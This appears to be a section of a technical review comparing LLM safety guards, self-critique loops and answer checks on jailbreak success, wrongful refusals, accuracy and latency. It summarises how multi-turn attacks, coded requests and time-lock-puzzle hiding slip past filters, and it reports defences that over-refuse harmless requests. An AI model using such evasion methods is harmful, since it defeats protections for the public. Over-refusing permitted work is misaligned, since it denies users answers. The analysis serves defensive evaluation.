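Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) report a partial test in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* They trained small classifiers to label answers as safe or unsafe, then tried adding information such as the question, the emotion of the answer, or whether the answer followed logically from the question. Adding the question was the only change that significantly improved accuracy with all three text encoders.

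This supports giving a critic the request as well as the draft. But the test set wasn't made up of coded exchanges, so the results show only that including the request helps on average, not how much it would help against a code like "food flavorings". Catching such codes is the clearest theoretical advantage of a later check, because an input guard can't catch them if the request looks innocent.

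### Harm spread over several turns

The guards helped somewhat against ActorAttack, which Wang and colleagues tested with 600 prepared queries. On both target models, GuardReasoner did about four percentage points better when run after the model answered than when run before. When run before the answer, WildGuard and GuardReasoner each let through about three-quarters of the queries to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When those queries still failed, it was mostly because the model itself refused them.

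Wang and colleagues tested 13 guard configurations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct against X-Teaming, an attack that adjusts its plan as the conversation develops. Twelve of them let through between 85% and 97% of attacks. GradientCuff, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in the target model's internal calculations, let through 64%, but on Vicuna-13B it let through 93%. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse result to Vicuna's weaker safety training, because GradientCuff relies on the target model's reaction to danger.

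Attackers who can observe a defence can revise their attempts until one succeeds, so a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks does not predict how well the defence will work in practice.

The guards in the later position also failed against X-Teaming, contrary to the prediction that a check on the whole conversation would do better. Wang and colleagues class these guards as "session-level", meaning that they can use the dialogue history, but access to the history is evidently not enough. A guard also needs training on conversations in which the harm builds up slowly, and a verdict on the response may still be "safe" if each step is mild. Self-critique has no obvious advantage here, since the plain self-check in the SafeBehavior experiments let through nearly every attack by Siege, another multi-turn method.

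### False positives in the two positions

Wang and colleagues measured false positives on 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 requests from OR-Bench that sound alarming but are harmless. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench requests when run before the model answered and fewer than 5% when run afterwards. If the least strict guard flagged almost nothing, their published rescaled scores imply rates of roughly 12% before and 2% after for WildGuard, and 10% and 2% for GuardReasoner.

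They credit the improvement to the guards' use of the conversation history, but these were single requests with no history, so the benefit must have come from the answer. For example, a question about poisons may sound threatening even when the answer is sensible advice on storing them safely.

The version of SelfDefend that looks for harmful passages in the request flagged 22.1% of the OR-Bench requests, the highest rate in the study. GradientCuff flagged the most ordinary instructions, at 8.3%, which would be too high for most products.

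For a guard like GuardReasoner, moving the check to after the answer barely changed average attack success but removed most of the false positives. A developer whose users often ask sensitive questions, such as nurses, has good reason to accept the extra wait.

### Self-verification with planted content

None of this shows whether the target model can do the checking itself. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) tested models whose context contained planted material, such as a false fact or an order to always recommend Python. "Contamination" is the share of answers that adopted this material. Most of the material was wrong or unwanted rather than dangerous, so the study measures resistance to manipulation more than safety.

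One defence was an instruction telling the model to verify, before responding, that its answer didn't adopt any planted preference or instruction.

| Model | Runs per condition | No defence | Told to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 70% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 100% | 55% |

With the extra step on Claude Sonnet 4, the result rose from 14 to 16 runs out of 20. That rise is too small to support Zhaohui Wang's argument that the step gave the model another chance to reaffirm the planted material.

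Even the 100 runs on GPT-4o-mini contain less information than their number suggests, because they are 25 repeats of four scenarios with random sampling turned off. Five of the six defences tested on that model gave rates of exactly 75%, 50% or 25%, which suggests that each scenario nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. The result is therefore better read as no change in four scenarios than as a precise estimate of zero effect.

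The instruction also differs from a critique-and-regenerate loop because the model had to check its answer before giving it, in the same conversation as the planted material, so there was no finished draft for a separate prompt to examine. When the study moved the check to a new conversation, contamination fell on all eight models tested. It fell from 14 of 20 runs to 3 on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but only from 10 to 8 on GLM-4-Plus and MiniMax-Text-01. When a different model did the checking, contamination was 10% or less on seven of the eight.

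Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the individual figures are rough. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence, and it agrees with the finding that GPT-5 judged its own code more accurately in a new conversation. Together, these results suggest that telling a model to "check your answer first" is a weak substitute for a separate critique.

### Self-verification in ten languages

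Atil and colleagues came closer to testing the full loop of critique and regeneration, but again in a single response. Their prompt told the model to write a full answer, label it safe or unsafe, and then either return it or revise the unsafe parts. They tested six models in ten languages, using plain harmful requests and two kinds of jailbreak.

The table gives the number of unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests before and after Atil and colleagues added self-verification. The requests were inside a jailbreak prompt that forbids the usual refusal phrases. The second figure in each pair is calculated from the percentage improvement they report.

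| Model | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% → 0.5% | 82% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% → 0% | 13% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% → 97.5% | 85.5% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% → 94% | 88% → 65.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5% → 90% | 72.5% → 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.5% → 84.5% | 87.5% → 84% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 verified its answers, almost none were unsafe in any of the ten languages. Without verification, the same jailbreak had succeeded 47.5% of the time in Swahili and 45% in Chinese. GPT-4o also improved a lot, but one in four of its Bengali answers was still unsafe. The small open models hardly benefited.

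In the table, self-verification against this jailbreak made Llama-3.1-70B much worse in English and somewhat worse in German, and it changed little in most other languages. This is hard to reconcile with Atil and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models gain more because they follow instructions better, since they count Llama-3.1-70B among the stronger models.

The prompt may be part of the problem, because its first step tells the model to answer the question in full, which could turn a refusal into an answer. The model also writes everything in one response, so an unsafe draft can stay in the text even if a safer version follows.

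Self-verification also made some models less safe on plain harmful requests. The most alarming figure is a "−1500%" improvement for Qwen2.5-7B in English on a second set of 520 requests, where unsafe answers rose from 3 to 48, or from 0.6% to about 9%. The deterioration is real, but the percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was so small. On the same requests in Swahili, self-verification cut the model's rate of unsafe answers from 36% to about 4%.

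Across all the tests, the languages that started with the most unsafe answers tended to end with the most. Developers can't assume that a critique prompt that works in English will make answers in other languages equally safe.

### Whether a weaker filter can catch everything

The experiments don't show whether a good enough guard could stop every attack. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no guard can do this if it has much less computing time than the model it protects.

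The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the solver has to square r over and over, t times, and extra computers don't speed this up. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

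For example, take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33. A solver needs ten squarings. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can replace the exponent 1,024 with 4, its remainder when divided by 20, and get the answer, 16, at once. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody can find the primes in time.

In the proof, a harmful instruction is hidden in a puzzle inside a request that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't. Without the solution, the filter can't distinguish the request from a harmless one, so it must either let harmful requests through or block harmless ones as well.

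The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter can't read the model's internals.
- Harmless requests vary enough to hide a puzzle among them.

The proof also shows only that some model exists for which filtering fails. That model has a special mode for finding and solving puzzles, and Ball and colleagues accept that this may look contrived. They reply that an outside body that imposes a filter needs the filter to work on every model, and that attackers have exploited cryptographic flaws that once seemed just as artificial. The first reply is fair for a regulator that has to protect the public from models it can't inspect, but less convincing for a company that trained the model and can test whether it behaves this way.

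Another objection is that a developer could use a stronger filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, answer that real guards are much smaller than the models they protect, because large ones would be slow and expensive. In the earlier version of the paper, they add that if a filter were as capable as the model, a developer could use the filter in place of the model. This second argument doesn't apply when the developer trusts the model enough to have it check its own work. Self-critique has the same computing power as the target model, so the theorem about weaker input filters doesn't cover it.

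A second theorem does cover checks on the answer, even by a critic with more computing power than the model, but only when the harm is too hard for the critic to work out. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They note that output filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a bomb are easy to recognise as harmful, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a check on such answers to fail.

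Popular accounts sometimes omit these conditions. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities. This is a stronger claim than the theorem, which concerns only the existence of certain models. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) say more carefully that input filtering alone can't guarantee safety if the filter uses substantially less computation than the model.

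The argument is a good reason not to rely on an input guard that uses little compute as the only protection against the worst harms. But a developer can't use the argument to work out whether a particular guard will miss one attack in ten or one in ten thousand.

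## Measuring wrongly refused requests and lost accuracy

Even an accurate guard can be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and its guard has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The guard flags 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the requests it flags are harmful.

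### How the traffic changes the result

*Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which tested whether language models can detect hidden manipulation in other models' answers, gives the general formula for precision, the share of flags that are right:

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful. For the same guard and a million requests, the formula gives these results:

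| Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 72,000 | 9,200 | 89% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 1% |

The top row uses the estimate in *PreAct-Bench* (2026) that about 8% of real queries are malicious. The right percentage for a given guard depends on its policy. A guard against all abusive language will encounter far more violations than a guard against biological weapons, so the lower rows are more realistic for the worst harms. The same guard would have a precision of 99% on a test set that is half harmful, but that result does not predict its precision in any of these cases.

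When harm is rare, a company can estimate its false positive rate without labelling any requests, because nearly all flags are mistakes. Anthropic found that its early classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is 19 extra refusals, so the estimate is rough. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 3,800 extra refusals.

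### What a false alarm costs

The 9,990 false alarms matter most if each one ends in a refusal. If the target model answers every harmful request that reaches it, a guard that blocks every flagged request will deny harmless users 9,990 answers and let 100 harmful answers through.

Suppose a critique-and-regenerate loop makes the same number of mistakes in judging drafts. If four in five rewrites of harmless drafts still answer the question, only 1,998 harmless users get a refusal. The other 7,992 get an answer, but they wait longer and it may be less detailed. If 5% of the rewrites of harmful drafts are still harmful, another 45 harmful answers get through. The loop answers about 178 more harmless requests for each extra harmful answer.

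Rerouting also makes a false alarm less disruptive, though users still notice it. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards.

### Ordinary requests and alarming ones

Most false alarms come from safe requests that look harmful, so a test on ordinary requests can miss them. Researchers use collections such as XSTest, which has 250 safe requests with alarming wording and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences that add safety text to the prompt led to refusals on fewer than 1% of science, maths and coding questions on average. On XSTest, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points, from a starting rate of 12%.

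Users of a coding assistant rarely ask questions like those in XSTest, but a nurse might ask several in a shift. Developers need to measure both wrongly refused requests and lost accuracy, and to weight the results by how often their own users send each kind of request.

### Eleven defences on six open models

*When LLM Defenses Backfire*, from July 2026, measured both kinds of refusal, along with safety and task accuracy. It tested 11 defences on six small open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses into full answers, partial refusals and full refusals.

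The study tested safety on XSTest's unsafe requests, and refusals on XSTest's safe requests and a set of ordinary requests to an assistant. It swaps XSTest's counts, reporting 250 unsafe requests and 200 safe ones. Its percentages fit the true counts of 200 unsafe and 250 safe, so each unsafe request accounts for half a percentage point.

These are averages over the six models. The refusal columns count only full refusals, because the study seems to have counted partial refusals inconsistently across models.

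| Defence | What it judges | Unsafe requests answered | Ordinary requests refused | Alarming but safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 18.5% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Perplexity filter | Request | 17.6% | 43.8% | 16.5% |
| Self-Defend | Request | 2.3% | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Self-Exam | Answer | 16.8% | 4.3% | 12.8% |

Self-Defend was the safest method on five of the six models, and it also refused more safe requests that sound alarming than any other method. Although the study describes it as "self-reflection", Self-Defend reflects on the request, and the study classes it as input reflection. Its refusals are therefore a warning about strict checks before the answer, not about self-critique. They also depend heavily on the model, as Self-Defend refused 81% of these requests on Mistral and 17% on Llama.

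Self-Exam, the relevant test of self-critique, has the model judge its own answer. Its safety gains were small and uneven. It cut the share of unsafe requests answered by 6 percentage points on Phi-3.5-mini, made no difference on Llama and did slightly worse than no defence on Gemma. But on all six models it led to more refusals of safe requests that sounded alarming. On Llama, these rose from 4.8% to 19.2%.

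Self-Exam's poor safety results may partly reflect how the study measures safety. It counts how many unsafe requests the model answered, but some of those answers can be harmless, and a good critic should let them through. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, checked 40 such answers from another small model by hand and found that six were safe. This doesn't justify Self-Exam's extra refusals. However, Self-Exam only blocks answers, so a loop that rewrote them might have avoided some of those refusals.

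### The advice to start with a perplexity filter

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, perplexity filtering refused between 43% and 45% of ordinary requests on every model, which is too many for a general-purpose assistant. It reduced the share of unsafe requests answered by less than one percentage point on average. These results are a strong argument against the paper's own recommendation of simple rules such as perplexity filtering as "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants.

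The advice is based on the filter's small compute needs and its small effect on task accuracy in tests. The exam questions in those tests are fluent and well formed, so they have low perplexity and pass the filter. XSTest's alarmingządquestions are also in tidy English, whereas real users write fragments, paste in code and make typing errors. This probably explains why the filter refused more ordinary requests than alarming ones.

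The safety test was also unfair to the filter because it contained plain unsafe questions and none of the unreadable attack strings that perplexity filtering can catch. A developer worried about those strings could still use the filter with a much higher cut-off, after checking it on real requests, but the study gives no reason to use the filter as a general defence.

### Lost accuracy

A defence can reduce accuracy by refusing questions or by making the answers worse. The study measured accuracy on maths, instruction-following, health and law for three of the six models. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

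| Defence | School maths | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 53% | 31% |
| Perplexity filter | 81% | 53% | 31% |
| Self-Exam | 81% | 52% | 31% |
| Self-Defend | 81% | 14% | 30% |
| Llama Guard, on the answer | 81% | 15% | 9% |

Self-Exam barely changed accuracy. Its largest loss on any test was 3.5 percentage points, for instruction-following on Llama. This is expected, because a check after generation leaves every draft that passes unchanged. A self-critique and regeneration loop should share this advantage, although its rewrites could introduce errors that Self-Exam can't.

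Self-Defend did much more damage, cutting Mistral's maths score from 55% to 1%. It also refused 68% of ordinary requests to Mistral, so refusals may account for much of that loss.

Llama Guard's results are harder to explain. It can only block answers, so it would have had to block nearly every law question to reduce accuracy to 9%, about the score from guessing among ten options. Yet it raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by less than two percentage points on the models with published figures. It may have blocked more health and law questions because they mention drugs and crimes more often, but an error in how the test handled its output seems at least as likely.

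Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 allows an unusually clean comparison because the two are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1, the more permissive version, scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of engineering and scientific command-line tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap is probably due to Fable's classifiers flagging some of the work, since most products built on Fable 5.1 send flagged requests to an older model. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

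### Questions with both harmless and harmful uses

The best argument for judging answers is that some requests reveal little about the user's purpose. OpenAI gave o3, a model it had trained to refuse harmful requests, two versions of its fireworks question that asked for the same technical details. The model answered fully when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". A full answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases, so judging by apparent intent led o3 to the wrong decision in at least one of them.

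Safe completion judges the answer rather than the request. The test in OpenAI's policy is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, declined to give the technical details even for the engineering version. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

During training, each answer earned a reward:

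reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, each from 0 to 1. A full answer with dangerous details might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe partial answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can. The formula doesn't guarantee strict adherence to the safety policy, although OpenAI describes it that way, because a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.7 would get a higher reward than the safe partial answer.

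OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, safe completion improved safety on requests with both benign and malicious uses and kept it about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of that rise could come from more informative refusals, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a response with safety advice 2. On 620 requests related to biological risks, the safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained model and about half a point more helpful.

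GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. Of its unsafe answers to the biology requests, 14.7% could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completion may explain only part of the difference.

This evidence is about training, so it doesn't show how well a self-critique loop would apply OpenAI's test to a draft. Even trained models had trouble with images. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions of any family tested, at only 7.9% on average.

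### Whether checking the answer rescues harmless requests

Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested their guard, Jev, as a check on answers in a running system. Jev gives each text a probability of being harmful. They used it with a small Qwen model on 720 harmful requests and the 250 safe requests in XSTest.

| Set-up | Harmful requests answered | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 73.2% | 1.2% |
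| Block requests scoring 0.5 or more | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Block requests scoring 0.9 or more | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| The same, and check answers to requests scoring 0.3 to 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% |

Refusals fall by more than half between the second and last rows. The third row shows that this drop came entirely from the higher threshold for blocking requests, not from the answer check. Adding the answer check caused six more wrong refusals and stopped seven answers to harmful requests. One of the wrong refusals was for a question about staging a massacre for a TV show, which the stricter request guard had allowed.

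This seems to conflict with the results from Wang and colleagues, whose guards flagged far fewer harmless requests when they judged the answer. But Wang and colleagues moved the whole check from the request to the answer, while Cognetti and Krishnamachari added a second check on the answer. Checking the answer can reduce refusals if it replaces a block on the request, but can only add to them if that block stays in place. Jev also read the answers without the requests, so it may have lacked context that would have cleared some of them.

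### Refusing early when the topic is too dangerous

For a few topics, a developer may reasonably block or reroute nearly everything before the target model answers. The guard from the start of this section blocks about 11 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches, which is well worth it to stop an attack with a biological weapon. The 45 harmful rewrites that the loop let through would be unacceptable for these topics, however many harmless users it helped.

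Judging the answer is also harder in these areas, because a critic has to identify which details would help a weapons developer, whereas a guard only has to recognise the topic. Sometimes no safe partial answer exists, because legitimate work needs the same details. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

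Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers therefore tends to unlock a request in the margin rather than a dangerous one. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and says that waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

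A wide margin can also block more harmless requests than the added protection justifies. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic's tests had shown that weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the classifier probably added little direct protection in return for the extra false alarms.

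Even OpenAI's approach involves judging the request. Under its policy, the model should refuse when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, including when the information itself would be allowed. A hospital assistant could use the same rule to block requests to make a poison, but it couldn't block all questions about toxicology, because its users need to ask about overdoses.

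## Working out the delay and the computing cost

A user who watches an answer appear word by word cares most about the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. The company running the service also cares about the total time, which roughly reflects how long its hardware is busy. An input guard adds a little to both. A critique-and-regenerate loop adds only slightly more to the total time but greatly delays the first token.

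### Formulas for four arrangements

The formulas use these terms, shown with the values for a worked example:

- r is the time the target model takes to read the request and start its answer (0.2 seconds).
- n is the number of tokens in the answer (500), and d is the time per token (10 ms).
- g is the time the input guard takes (50 ms).
- c is the time a critique takes (0.3 seconds).
- p is the share of drafts that the model regenerates (2%), and w is the extra time each of those takes (1.5 seconds).
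- k is the number of tokens between checks during generation (20), and s is the time per check (50 ms).

In the table, "max" means the larger of two values, and the guard is assumed to pass the request.

| Arrangement | First token | Example | Mean total time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, then model | g + r | 0.25 s | g + r + nd | 5.25 s |
| Guard and model in parallel | max(g, r) | 0.20 s | max(g, r + nd) | 5.20 s |
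| Full draft, then critique | r + nd + c | 5.50 s | r + nd + c + pw | 5.53 s |
| Checks during generation | r + kd + s | 0.45 s | r + nd + s | 5.25 s |

The main disadvantage of replacing the guard with the loop is that the answer can no longer be streamed. The mean total time rises by about 5%, but the first token takes 22 times as long to arrive. People read far more slowly than 100 tokens a second, so a user with a streamed answer effectively waits only a quarter of a second. With the loop, the user looks at an empty screen for 5.5 seconds.

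The 1.5 seconds for a regenerated draft would cover 0.2 seconds of reading, a 100-token answer and a second critique. If every rewrite were as long as the original, each would take 5.5 seconds and the mean total would be only 5.61 seconds.

### Checking while the model writes

The last row of the table assumes that the model keeps writing while a guard checks the previous 20 tokens. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that works this way, one sentence at a time. A buffer holds each sentence until the guard approves it. The user notices only the wait for the first sentence, provided that each check (s) takes no longer than writing the next sentence (kd, or 0.2 seconds here). If the model paused for all 25 checks, the total would rise to 6.45 seconds.

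*Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides a guard's decision time by the model's time per token to measure whether the guard can keep up. If the ratio is below 1, the guard can check each token before the model produces the next one. In the example the ratio is 5, so the guard couldn't check every token without slowing the answer, but it has plenty of time to check every sentence.

Frequent checks also give the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but it flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point.

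Even a small delay per token adds up over a long answer. *ADTGuard* (2026) tested a guard that monitors the model throughout generation, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and answers of 1,024 tokens. With the guard, the first token took 127 ms instead of 104 ms, and the full answer took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3. Nearly all of the extra 2.4 seconds came from adding 2.3 ms to each token. A 0.3-second critique would add much less total time, but users would probably still prefer the guard because they could start reading almost at once.

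Guards of this kind can also slow the reading of the prompt. *PGuard* (2026) found that this stage was the main source of overhead for a guard built into the target model, because a simple version of the guard updated its state one token at a time while the model read many at once. The guard's developers made it process tokens in parallel and computed risk scores only where the service would use them.

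### Short answers, long answers and pictures

For a 20-token answer, users see the first token after 0.25 seconds with the guard and the whole answer after 0.7 seconds with the loop. Few would mind the difference, but the critique adds 75% to the model's working time, because reading the request and writing the answer take only 0.4 seconds together. For a 2,000-token answer, the critique adds about 1.5%, or somewhat more if the longer draft takes longer to read, but with the loop, users wait 20.5 seconds to see anything.

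The loop's delay is less striking when the target model reasons before answering. If the model in the example reasoned for 10 seconds, the first token would appear after 10.25 seconds with the guard and 15.5 seconds with the loop.

For requests with pictures, the delay depends on which ones need a caption. Suppose the model takes 0.2 seconds to read the input and 0.5 seconds to write a 50-token caption, or 0.7 seconds in total. If a text-only guard needs the caption to judge the request, every user waits for it, and the first token appears after 0.95 seconds instead of 0.25. Restating the request in plain language, as Zhang and colleagues' defence does, takes another call to the model. ECSO needs captions only for flagged drafts, so at a 2% flag rate they add 0.014 seconds on average, although its users already can't see the response as it is written because ECSO checks the full draft first.

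A guard that reads images directly doesn't need a caption. *Protect* (2025) reports that its guard takes a median of 65 ms to label a text and 107 ms to label an image. The extra 42 ms is far less than the 0.7 seconds it takes to write a caption, so speed is a good reason to prefer a guard with vision if its accuracy is acceptable.

Protect also explains its verdicts without making users wait longer. It writes the label before the explanation, and the service acts as soon as the label arrives. The full output, including the explanation, takes about 650 ms for text and 740 ms for images. Writing the label first doesn't work for guards that have to reason before they decide, such as the one in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), which took about ten times as long as a version without reasoning.

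### The same guard before and after the answer

Wang and colleagues measured extra delay as the average response time with a guard minus the average without one. For every guard they tested in both positions, the delay was greater after the answer than before it. On a scale from 1 for the shortest delay of any guard to 0 for the longest, these were the scores on OR-Bench's harmless but alarming requests:

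| Guard | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| WildGuard | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Most guards added no more than half a second, and several that screened requests added almost nothing. The exception was GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning. It was much slower when run before the answer than WildGuard was when run after it, so the choice of guard affected total time more than its position did.

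Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between guard positions partly to the need to wait for the model to finish. But the model has to write the answer in either case, so by the formulas this wait delays the first token without adding to the total time. The extra total time must come from elsewhere, such as the longer text that the later guard has to read, or the answers that an early guard prevents the model from writing. Wang and colleagues' measure also leaves out the loss of streaming, so it greatly understates the delay users would notice from a check after the answer.

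Running a guard in parallel can hide its delay, but the guard still needs hardware. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested guards for a system that processes encrypted text. With a second GPU, the guards did not delay the finished answer, because each verdict was ready before the model had generated all 200 tokens. When Llama Guard instead shared the target model's encrypted batches, the system could handle eight requests at a time rather than sixteen. Even with a second GPU, a service that streams its answers would have to hold back the first tokens until the verdict arrived.

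### Token costs by type of defence

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* counted the tokens that each defence used on ordinary requests to an assistant. These are the averages per request for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Type of defence | Example | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67 | 504 | 12.5 s |
| Rule on the request | Perplexity filter | 77 | 544 | 13.4 s |
| Reflection on the request | Self-Defend | 214 | 532 | 13.5 s |
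| Check on the answer | Llama Guard | 789 | 502 | 12.4 s |
| Check on the answer | Self-Exam | 624 | 560 | 14.0 s |
| Several rounds | SmoothLLM | 404 | 3,016 | 75.2 s |

SmoothLLM has the model answer several scrambled copies of the request and compares the answers. It used about six times as many tokens as the undefended model and took six times as long. The times depend on the hardware and software, so the study recommends treating them as relative measures.

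Self-Exam is the closest of these to the critique step in a loop. It added 2.5% to 12% to the total time across the six models, similar to the 6% that the critique adds in the worked example. On Llama, it read over 550 extra tokens and wrote about 55. At 25 ms per written token, the writing accounts for 1.4 of the extra 1.5 seconds. A developer could therefore remove most of the critique's delay by asking for a one-word verdict, or by reading word probabilities as Progressive Self-Reflection does. The critic would then need to write a full critique only for drafts it flags.

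The study lists Llama Guard as one of the two most expensive defences because it reads long instructions. But Llama Guard added less than 3% to the total time on every model with published figures. Its cost depends on how the developer pays. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and the guard costs as much per token as the target model, Llama Guard raises the bill by about 27% and Self-Exam by about 32%. The extra reading costs very little on hardware that the developer already runs.

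A separate guard also takes up memory. Wang and colleagues found that guards built on language models generally used the most memory, and that GuardReasoner used more than any other guard. Self-critique needs no second set of model parameters because the target model is already loaded.

### Why the slowest calls matter more than the mean

In the worked example, the loop takes a mean of 5.53 seconds, with about 98% of users waiting 5.5 seconds and 2% waiting 7 seconds. Because the mean doesn't show this spread, developers also report percentiles. The 90th percentile is the time within which 90% of calls finish, and the 99th percentile is the time that the slowest 1% exceed.

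A delay that affects only 1% of guard calls still reaches many users. If a service checks both the request and the answer, a conversation with 20 exchanges needs 40 guard calls. If slow calls occur independently, the chance that at least one of the 40 is among the slowest 1% is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a guard from a small text encoder and a simple classifier. The encoder takes about 35 ms whichever classifier follows it. With the fastest classifiers, a typical call is quick but the slowest calls are not:

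| Classifier | Mean | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53 ms | 41 ms | 326 ms |
| LightGBM | 55 ms | 42 ms | 285 ms |
| HistGradientBoosting | 70 ms | 53 ms | 464 ms |

The 99th percentile is between seven and nine times the median for these three. It comes from only 100 requests, so one or two slow calls largely determine it. Even so, a guard with these delays couldn't be guaranteed to respond within 100 ms. The headline figure of 37.6 ms is also too low for a full call, because Ahmed and colleagues added up the separately timed steps for LightGBM, which leaves out overheads such as converting data and waiting for the GPU.

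Slow calls can also undo the benefit of running a guard in parallel. A 41 ms guard call finishes well within the 0.2 seconds the model takes to process the request, so it adds no delay. A 326 ms call delays the first token by about 0.13 seconds.

These results don't show that small guards are slow, because the hardware differed. Reflex-Guard ran on a T4, an older and much less powerful GPU than the H100 used in the Protect tests. In those tests, the median delay was 22 ms for WildGuard and 28 ms for Llama Guard 4, though both are hundreds of times larger than Reflex-Guard's encoder. A developer should compare guards on the hardware that will run them.

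*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber made a much larger guard respond predictably. The guard has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It outputs one token, either "allow" or "block", so almost all its work is processing the input. About 93% of that input is the same policy text each time, and the system stores the results of processing that text for reuse. Self-critique could reuse stored results in the same way if its prompt put the safety policy before the request and draft.

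At loads of 5 to 50 requests per second on one chip, the median delay was 19 to 25 ms and the 90th percentile was 57 to 61 ms. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 ms, passing 100 ms at 30 requests per second. Developers would have had little warning of this from the median alone, so they need to test a guard at their busiest expected load.

Pal and colleagues' figures exclude network and application time. They decided against using models through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs partly because the network delay made a 100 ms limit too hard to meet. Their system rejects any guard prompt longer than 4,096 tokens, which keeps the slowest calls short but affects 2.1% of traffic. If those rejections block users, they could cause more wrongly refused requests than the guard's own mistakes, which Pal and colleagues put at under 1%.

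A design that sends hard cases to a second model has slow calls built in. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, gives the time for one request as

T = T₁ + e × (T₂ + T₃)

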